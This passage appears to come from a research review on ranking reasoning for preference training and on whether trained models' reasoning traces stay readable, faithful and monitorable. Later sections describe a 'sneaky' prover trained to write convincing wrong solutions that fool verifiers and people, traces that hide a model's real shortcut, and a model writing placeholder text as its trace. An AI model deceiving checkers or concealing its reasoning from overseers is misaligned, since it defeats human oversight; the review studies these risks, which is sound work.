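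Two successes out of eight are still weaker evidence that a step is correct than six. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a statistical model of the labelling to derive that positive labels are least reliable when few continuations succeed. A low count may mean that the step is wrong and the model occasionally corrects it, or that the step is right but the model often fails to use it. A person can often tell which by reading the step, but not from the count alone.

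Both research groups regard the dependence on the model as a defect, since whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it. They are right if the aim is to find mistakes. But if a developer already knows that both steps are correct and wants the one that suits a particular student, the value should depend on that student. One way to test this would be to train one copy of a student on correct steps with high values and another on correct steps with low values. None of these studies did so, which leaves step values as a plausible but untested way to choose between A and B.

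### How probable the reasoning makes the answer

Sampling eight continuations for every step takes a lot of computation. If the developer knows the right answer, a single pass through the model is enough to measure how probable that answer is after a given piece of reasoning. This method ignores the probability of the reasoning itself, unlike choosing whole solutions by their probability under the student.

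*It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces COALITION, a method built on this measure and meant to improve small models without help from larger ones. The method first trains two copies of a small model on different halves of the same instruction data, so that the copies will write differently. Each copy then writes reasoning for a question and revises both its own reasoning and the other's.

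The researchers use another copy of the model, trained on all the instruction data, to measure how probable the right answer is after each piece of reasoning. Of the two original pieces, they label the one that makes the right answer more probable "chosen" and the other "rejected", and they do the same with the two revisions of a piece. They keep a pair only if the chosen reasoning makes the right answer more probable than it is with no reasoning, and they train both copies on the pairs with DPO. For a new question, a small classifier picks which copy should write and which should revise.

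To evaluate the method, they put the resulting reasoning in Llama-3-8B's prompt and measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K and four tests of language understanding and common sense. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Reasoning in the prompt | GSM8K | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 57.7 | 76.2 |
| COALITION | 81.1 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 63.2 | 82.1 |
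| With the model's own ratings instead of answer probability | 78.2 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 60.2 | 77.5 |
| Without the filter on pairs | 75.5 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 77.4 |
| With one copy of the model instead of two | 71.7 | 69.3 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 75.2 |
| With one copy, its own ratings and no filter | 72.2 | 68.2 | 75.2 | 55.4 | 76.2 |

The full method raised accuracy by about five points on every dataset. It also improved five other models, which had 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 6.8 points.

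Ranking reasoning by answer probability worked better than asking the small model to rate it, by an average of three points. Other parts of the method mattered more. The filter added about five points. With a single copy of the model, accuracy was lower than with no reasoning at all, and ranking by answer probability was no better overall than using the model's own ratings, even with the filter. A probable reason is that one model's attempts are too similar for any ranking to make much difference.

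The comparison also used a weak judge, since an 8-billion-parameter model is not good at rating reasoning. Patnaik and colleagues did not ask people or a stronger model to rank the same pairs. The experiment shows that a small model's answers are a better guide for ranking reasoning than its ratings.

### Reasoning that merely states the answer

An obvious objection to this score is that a text can make the answer probable just by stating it. Suppose a model gives "12" a probability of 0.60 when it sees only the question. This figure and the others here are made up.

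| Text before the answer | Probability of "12" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Solution A | 0.97 |
| Solution B | 0.98 |
| "The answer is 12." | 0.99 |

The bare statement scores highest because the model only has to copy the number. It also passes COALITION's filter, since 0.99 is more than 0.60. If it is paired with B, DPO pushes the model away from working through the problem and towards stating a result. Even between A and B, the score would mostly reflect how clearly each solution repeats its final number. The difference of 0.01 gives almost no information about the reasoning, but it counts as a full preference in training.

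COALITION has some protection against this. The two copies aren't given the right answer while they write, so they can state it only if they work it out or guess it. Guessing works poorly on hard problems, because confidently stating a wrong answer makes the right one less probable. The protection is much weaker on easy problems, where the model can often produce the answer without any steps. Cetin and colleagues needed an explicit penalty because their teacher was given the solution. Evidence Gain avoids most of the problem by measuring the effect on solutions to other questions.

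The score can also favour reasoning with doubtful steps. In one of Patnaik and colleagues' examples, an employee earns $600 a month and has just completed five years of service, after which her salary rises each year by 10 per cent of its initial level. The question asks for her annual salary three years later. The reasoning they present as correct gives her one rise on completing five years and only two more over the next three. This produces the expected answer of $9,360, but a reader might expect three rises in those three years.

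Several reinforcement learning methods use the same principle without building pairs. They are meant for questions with a known answer but no program that can reliably check a response against it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the reasoning as a hidden variable whose role is to make the known answer more probable. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, which has the model write a reasoning trace, replaces the model's answer with the reference answer, and uses the probability the model assigns to it as the reward.

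*RLPR* (2025) uses the ordinary mean of the reference answer's token probabilities rather than the geometric mean, so that one unexpected word doesn't sharply lower the reward for good reasoning. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, perhaps because the model would have used a synonym for the middle word, the geometric mean is 0.20 and the ordinary mean is 0.60.

These rewards are closer to RLVR than they look. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that VeriFree's reward equals the average right-or-wrong reward the model would get if it sampled many answers after the same trace. If the right answer has a probability of 0.7 after a trace, the reward is 0.7 under VeriFree and averages 0.7 under RLVR. If A and B both make 12 almost certain, they get almost the same reward, so training still hardly favours one over the other.

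Like RLVR, VeriFree struggles with very hard questions, because a model learns nothing when it gives the right answer a probability near zero. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability helps, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand then counts as much as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty.

### Branching at the least confident token

Methods that score whole pieces of reasoning do not show which part made the difference. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, look instead for the point at which the model was least sure how to go on. Their method, CGPO, works as follows:

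1. The model writes a solution. For each token, the researchers record the probability the model gave it, which they call its confidence.
2. They find the token with the lowest confidence and keep everything before it as a shared beginning.
3. They take the eight tokens the model considered most probable at that point, and a separate reward model scores each of them.
4. The model continues once from the highest-scoring token and once from the lowest-scoring one. Each continuation stops when confidence drops below a threshold or the solution ends.
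5. The continuation from the best token becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the model trains on the pair with a version of DPO.

Suppose the model writes "10 per cent of 80 is 8, and" and then has low confidence in the next word. The eight candidates might include "half", "5" and "twice". If the reward model scores "half" high and "5" low, the preferred continuation will be "half of that is 4" and the rejected one "5 per cent of 80 is 4". Both are correct. CGPO doesn't check whether the rejected continuation contains a mistake, so in some pairs the two continuations are presumably about equally good, and the reward model's scores determine which is preferred.

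The main baseline was Step-DPO, a 2024 method that finds the first mistake in a wrong solution and pairs the mistaken step with a correct one, so one step in each pair should be clearly better. Its pairs come from stronger models or human annotators, whereas in CGPO the model being trained writes both continuations. The researchers trained seven models with each method on the same number of pairs, just under 11,000.

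On average, CGPO raised accuracy by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.2 points on MATH, while Step-DPO raised it by 0.8 and 0.6. CGPO did better in all 14 comparisons, which is good evidence that it worked better for these models, but its lead was half a point or less in eight of them. One weak model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accounts for nearly half of CGPO's total lead on GSM8K, because it gained 4.0 points with CGPO and lost 0.4 with Step-DPO.

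### Does low confidence come before mistakes?

The idea for CGPO came partly from a pilot study of 200 wrong answers, 100 from each of two models. GPT-5 located the first mistake in each answer. The mistake came after the token the model was least confident about in 78 of the 100 answers from one model and 72 of the 100 from the other. The researchers conclude that models are often confused well before they make a mistake, and that training should therefore start from the point of confusion.

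The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. If mistakes tend to come late in a solution, most tokens precede the first mistake, and a random token might precede it nearly as often as the least confident one does. The researchers did not report how often a random token does. They also looked only at wrong answers, although every correct solution has a least confident token too.

Many of the roughly 21,000 least confident tokens they counted appear to be choices of wording. Numbers made up 18.0 per cent of these tokens and 17.5 per cent of all tokens, so low confidence was hardly more common at numbers than elsewhere. Conjunctions made up 9.2 per cent of the least confident tokens, compared with 4.0 per cent of all tokens. Low confidence at "and" or "so" can still matter if the rest of the solution depends on that word, but it need not reflect uncertainty about the mathematics.

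### What the comparison with Step-DPO tests

Lu and colleagues attribute CGPO's success to letting models explore "non-human-like" paths. The term refers to where CGPO cuts the text. Step-DPO divides a solution into steps a reader would recognise, while CGPO cuts it wherever the model's confidence is low, possibly in the middle of a sentence. The resulting sentences may look ordinary, and nobody asked readers to judge the reasoning or choose between continuations.

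CGPO and Step-DPO also differ in who wrote the pairs and how the winner was picked, so the main comparison can't show which difference mattered. The researchers' further tests on two models help to separate the effects of these differences.

| Training pairs | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 39.3 | 87.9 | 54.2 |
| Step-DPO | 84.8 | 40.2 | 88.4 | 54.6 |
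| Step-DPO, with the text cut where confidence is low | 84.4 | 40.2 | 88.1 | 54.5 |
| CGPO without a reward model | 83.8 | 39.5 | 88.9 | 54.4 |
| CGPO with Math-Shepherd's reward model | 84.1 | 40.2 | 88.2 | 54.7 |
| CGPO with Zhang and colleagues' reward model | 84.1 | 40.7 | 88.3 | 55.0 |
| CGPO with its usual reward model | 86.4 | 40.7 | 89.8 | 55.0 |

In the most direct test of the cuts, the researchers took Step-DPO's pairs and moved the boundaries to points of low confidence. Accuracy stayed the same in one column of the table and fell slightly in the other three. This counts against the idea that non-human-like cuts are better in themselves. The researchers suggest that these cuts may still work better on text the student wrote itself.

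The choice of reward model mattered more. With either of the alternatives, CGPO fell slightly behind Step-DPO on GSM8K for both trained models. The usual reward model, which comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, suits the method because it can score single tokens. Zhang and colleagues' model is excellent at finding mistakes in finished steps but not necessarily good at scoring single tokens. CGPO therefore tests more than a model's own confidence, since confidence determines where the two continuations begin but a separate reward model determines which is preferred.

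The version without a reward model comes closer to such a test. It ranks the most probable of the eight tokens above the least probable, so it trains the model to favour its most probable token where it was least confident. This raised the two models' accuracy by 2.0 and 1.0 points on GSM8K and by 0.2 points each on MATH.

Researchers could test human ranking by showing readers the two continuations from each branching point and asking which is better. One copy of the student would train on the readers' choices and another on the reward model's, with the same text in both datasets. If readers mostly agreed with the reward model, CGPO's gains would not be evidence against human ranking.

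### Pairing correct solutions with each other

A rise in accuracy after preference training does not prove that the preferences were good. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) made rejected steps by replacing the digits in correct steps with random digits. Training on these pairs raised an 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.4 to 58.9 per cent. The preferences were correct but trivial, and creating them required no judgement of reasoning quality.

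Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, went further and included plainly wrong preferences. They had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt 3,500 mathematical problems several times and built four sets of pairs from its solutions. In one set, they labelled a correct solution "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected". In another, they reversed the labels. The other two sets paired correct solutions with correct ones and incorrect solutions with incorrect ones. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO.

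Before training, the model scored about 71.1 per cent on mathematics. It scored higher after training on any of the sets, including the reversed pairs, which preferred wrong answers to right ones. Scores after training ranged from 71.9 per cent with pairs of incorrect solutions to 73.0 per cent with conventional pairs. The differences were smaller on science and engineering questions, where the model scored 57.3 per cent with conventional pairs, 56.7 per cent with pairs of correct solutions and 56.6 per cent with reversed pairs.

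Pairs of correct solutions match the case of A and B, and training on them helped a little. But Lee and colleagues do not explain how they decided which correct solution to prefer. If they chose at random, the gain came from something other than the ranking, such as practice on a capable model's solutions. The reversed pairs also suggest this, because a model can hardly have improved by learning to prefer wrong answers. With gains of one or two points, the same explanation could also account for part of the improvement from CGPO and COALITION.

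The researchers conclude that much of the useful training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the answer. They paired solutions from a strong model with solutions from a much weaker one and had another language model rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in ratings worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Differences in how well the steps followed from one another were the most reliable guide for choosing pairs.

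This fits the idea that near ties add little to training, but the evidence is incomplete. The study did not test 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, which might have done just as well. The qualities were also hard to separate, because the 1,000 pairs that differed most in step-by-step coherence overlapped by 87 per cent with the 1,000 that differed most in overall strategy. The ratings also came from a model rather than people.

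The researchers could learn more by training on the same pairs of correct solutions twice, once with the better-rated solution as the winner and once with the labels swapped. If accuracy rose equally both times, it would hardly matter who ranked the solutions or how they did it.

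## Audits of whether trained models' reasoning stays readable

A ranking that makes no difference to what a model learns may still matter to the people who use the model. Someone who asks whether a beam will hold a given load often cannot check the answer directly, and has to decide from the written reasoning whether to rely on it. A solution is therefore better in part if people can easily follow and check it, even if this is a poor guide to training. People who oversee models have a similar interest in being able to read their reasoning traces.

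This is a strong reason to keep human judgement, but it assumes that people can learn something about the answer or the model from reading the text, which depends on more than whether the text is readable.

### Readable, correct and faithful

A trace that is easy to follow can still contain mistakes, and one without mistakes may not describe how the model produced its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does. If a model recalls at once that 15 per cent of 80 is 12 and then writes out solution B, the trace is readable and correct but not faithful.

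*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reasoning trace that is readable but partly wrong. In it, the model calculates that a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5. It then rejects this result, cites an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92, but still answers 5. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, would give this trace full marks for legibility, because a person can follow it, and for coverage, because it contains every step needed to reach 5. They don't score faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly.

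Reward models may also give high scores to solutions that are coherent but wrong. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that predict whether a mathematical solution is correct. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting half the solution's steps. When one reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, accuracy averaged 66.5 per cent over four benchmarks with the question and 66.1 per cent without it. The researchers conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. But a worked solution usually repeats the figures it uses, so the question may add little information. Putting random numbers into the question changed the scores much more than deleting it, which suggests that the models do compare the solution with the question when given both.

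### What rewarding correct answers does to the reasoning

Nothing in RLVR's reward requires the trace to be useful to anyone. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to it. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tests whether the trace affects the answer. They cut the trace off after each token in turn, force the model to answer, and record the probability of the answer it originally gave:

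CIR = average over all cut-off points k of D(p(k), p(full))

p(k) is that probability after the first k tokens, p(full) is the probability after the whole trace, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. With base-2 logarithms, D is about 0.005 between probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98, and about 0.79 between 0.05 and 0.98. If a model already gave "12" a probability of 0.95 before writing solution B, its CIR would be near zero. If that probability stayed at 0.05 for the first half of the trace and then jumped to 0.98, CIR would be about 0.39.

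Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether a trace is self-contained enough for someone else to get the answer from it, which is necessary for checking it. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining steps, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Solution A would pass, because "0.15 × 80" is enough to work out 12 without the question. SR doesn't test whether the trace is correct, so a trace that multiplied the wrong numbers would also pass as long as the two answers matched.

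Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise, one at a time. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the trace hardly affected the answer. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63 per cent of the tasks with smaller improvements.

The obvious explanation is that the model did not need the trace for these tasks. To test this, the researchers trained it to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, models that wrote a trace were about 5 points less accurate on average than models that did not. On the other tasks, writing a trace made them 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here" as its trace, the placeholder text from its instructions. Readers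 would be right to reject this trace, but rejecting it would probably not improve the model's accuracy on the puzzle.

On more than half of the tasks, CIR and SR did not fall. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent. Mei and colleagues also saw the judged quality of solutions rise during their training on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee useful reasoning, but it often produces it when a task requires several steps.

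### Two remedies

A little supervised fine-tuning before RLVR made a large difference. For eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, the researchers had a stronger model, o3-mini, write traces as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these traces, without the final answers, and then applied RLVR.

| Teaching traces used before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
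| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without these traces and reached roughly 50 to 63 per cent with larger sets of them. Here, explanations meant for a learner also helped the model, but they came from a much better model, so the methods they used may have mattered more than their clarity.

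The other remedy, which needs no example traces, adds either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Each addition generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same. A model could raise SR just by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved.

Rewarding CIR has a different weakness. A trace of filler that reveals the answer only in its last few words could score well, because the answer would be improbable until then. The researchers found more concrete steps and calculations in the new traces, but a language model made that assessment and no people read them. The results show that developers can make reasoning more self-contained without losing accuracy, at least on these tasks and with small models, but not that people would find the reasoning easier to check.

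### How readable are the traces of larger models?

Emmons and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score traces from five 2025 reasoning models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. Legibility ranged from 97.3 per cent for Qwen3 to 99.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage ranged from 95.3 to 99.4 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2 per cent for legibility, although people in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment found its traces tiring to read.

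The scoring rules can explain the difference. They do not penalise length or wrong turns, and the rater is a language model, which does not get tired. In its validation tests, the rater only had to recognise gross damage, such as text in a code or an invented language. The scores are good evidence that these models wrote in ordinary language and included most of the steps, but they give little indication of whether a busy person could find the step that matters in several pages of text.

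Roytburg and Sridhar, who ranked traces by how much they helped weaker models, got a different order. The two most accurate of their 12 reasoning models, both from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, came eleventh and ninth. But the next two, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third, so more accurate models had only a moderate tendency to write less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39). Longer traces generally helped more. R1's traces were among the most useful to weaker models, even though people found them hard to read.

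The weak models also judged a solution's correctness more accurately when it came with this kind of trace. On mathematical problems that most of the reasoning models had failed, the weak models detected wrong traces from Kimi K2 with an F1 score of 0.80 and those from R1 with 0.85, but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. On graduate-level science questions, the link between helpful traces and accurate checking disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the necessary knowledge.

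Preference training does not seem to encourage this kind of readability. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores of two ordinary reward models barely correlated with how much the traces helped a weaker model. A developer who wants reasoning that a weaker model can use would have to ask for it specifically.

### Does less readable text help the model?

Some models mix languages as they reason, which makes their reasoning harder to read for anyone who knows only one of the languages. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found mixed Chinese and English in 77 per cent of QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to mathematical problems in Chinese. When they blocked English words while the model wrote, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

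This is one of the few direct tests of whether a less readable habit helps, but it probably overstates the benefit. Blocking words forces a model to reason differently than it otherwise would, and a model trained from the start to reason in Chinese might lose less performance. The effect also depended on the problems. The model did better on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam when it had to stay in Chinese.

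Training experiments in Korean agree with the first result. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), models that reasoned only in Korean were clearly less accurate, and those that reasoned in English but kept key terms in Korean did best in most cases. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder tasks. This is consistent with mixing being helpful on hard problems, but models may also just fail to keep to one language when a problem is too hard for them. Li and colleagues noticed that the model often switched languages completely when it was making no progress, and that it often still failed after switching.

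A bilingual reader may have no trouble following reasoning that mixes languages, so these experiments concern readability for particular readers. They do not show that confused or incomplete reasoning helps.

### Training for solutions that a weaker checker can follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that are easy to check. They began by rewarding a model only for correct answers to school word problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training.

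The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

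Training on the sneaky solutions makes the verifier better at rejecting persuasive mistakes, so the helpful prover has to write solutions whose correctness the verifier can recognise. Although the prover was not rewarded for pleasing people, 75 contractors who made almost 16,000 timed judgements assessed the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as those from the model before training, and many more of them were correct.

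Accuracy was still lower than with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 60 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Training also produced a model that was good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a small pilot, people became worse at spotting these over the rounds, though the researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

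This is the best human evidence on readability in trained models because the contractors had to judge whether a solution was right, not whether they liked it, and the researchers knew the answer. The main limitation is that school word problems have short, fairly standard solutions. The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked with a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, but not with one ten times smaller or one as large as the prover.

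### Separating the trace from the explanation

The legibility tax arises partly because one text has to serve both the model and the reader. An alternative is to let the model reason in any form and to write a separate explanation for people.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against treating traces as something for users to read. They say that phrases like "wait a minute" resemble human thought but may not do the same job, and that readers who take them literally will trust answers too much. In their view, DeepSeek was wrong to try to stop R1 mixing languages, because this made the text look more interpretable without making it a reliable account of how the model works. They distinguish raw traces from explanations written afterwards. People give such explanations to teach or convince a listener, and these may reveal little about how the person reached the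 answer.

Some of their evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), an experiment with models trained from scratch on the step-by-step output of a formal solver. The models sometimes reached correct solutions through invalid traces, even though every trace in their training data was correct. Models trained on traces from other problems did about as well. This is good evidence that a trace can help a model without meaning what a reader takes it to mean. It is weaker evidence about large models that reason in English, because they learned what the words usually mean before they learned to write traces. The audit by Yu and colleagues also shows that answers on some tasks depend on the trace, since cutting it short changes them considerably.

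Kirchner and colleagues had proposed training a second model to turn the first model's working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The solver answered 57.0 per cent of school word problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in the ordinary game answered 22.3 per cent correctly. Kim and Lee note that this gap may exaggerate the advantage, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

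They observed that the text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test the translations on people. They call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, even if it takes a completely different route. For example, if the solver multiplies 0.15 by 80 and the translator writes solution B, the translation counts as faithful. So does a translation that argues for one of the solver's wrong answers, and this solver was wrong 43 per cent of the time.

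A user can check an answer using an explanation that differs from the model's original reasoning, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. An overseer checking whether the model took a forbidden shortcut needs the original trace, since a tidy translation could hide the shortcut. Separate explanations therefore remove one reason to make traces pleasant to read, but overseers still need to be able to understand the traces.

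Developers can also train models to disclose more in their traces. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, taught models to restate the problem, list the facts and make a plan before reasoning. Accuracy stayed similar to that of models trained on ordinary traces, and a language model judged the results easier to read. To test faithfulness, the researchers added a hint that "an authoritative professor" had given a particular answer, which was always correct. They looked at cases where the hint had turned a wrong answer into a right one. On AIME problems, the largest ReFIne model acknowledged the hint in 96 per cent of these cases, compared with 66 per cent for the model trained on ordinary traces. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 86 and 82 per cent.

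The format probably helped because it requires the model to list everything it has been given, including the hint. It may do less to reveal influences that are not in the prompt, such as a memorised answer. Levy and colleagues found that readers are poor at telling which steps of a trace affect later ones, so they are unlikely to notice just by reading that a trace omits such an influence.
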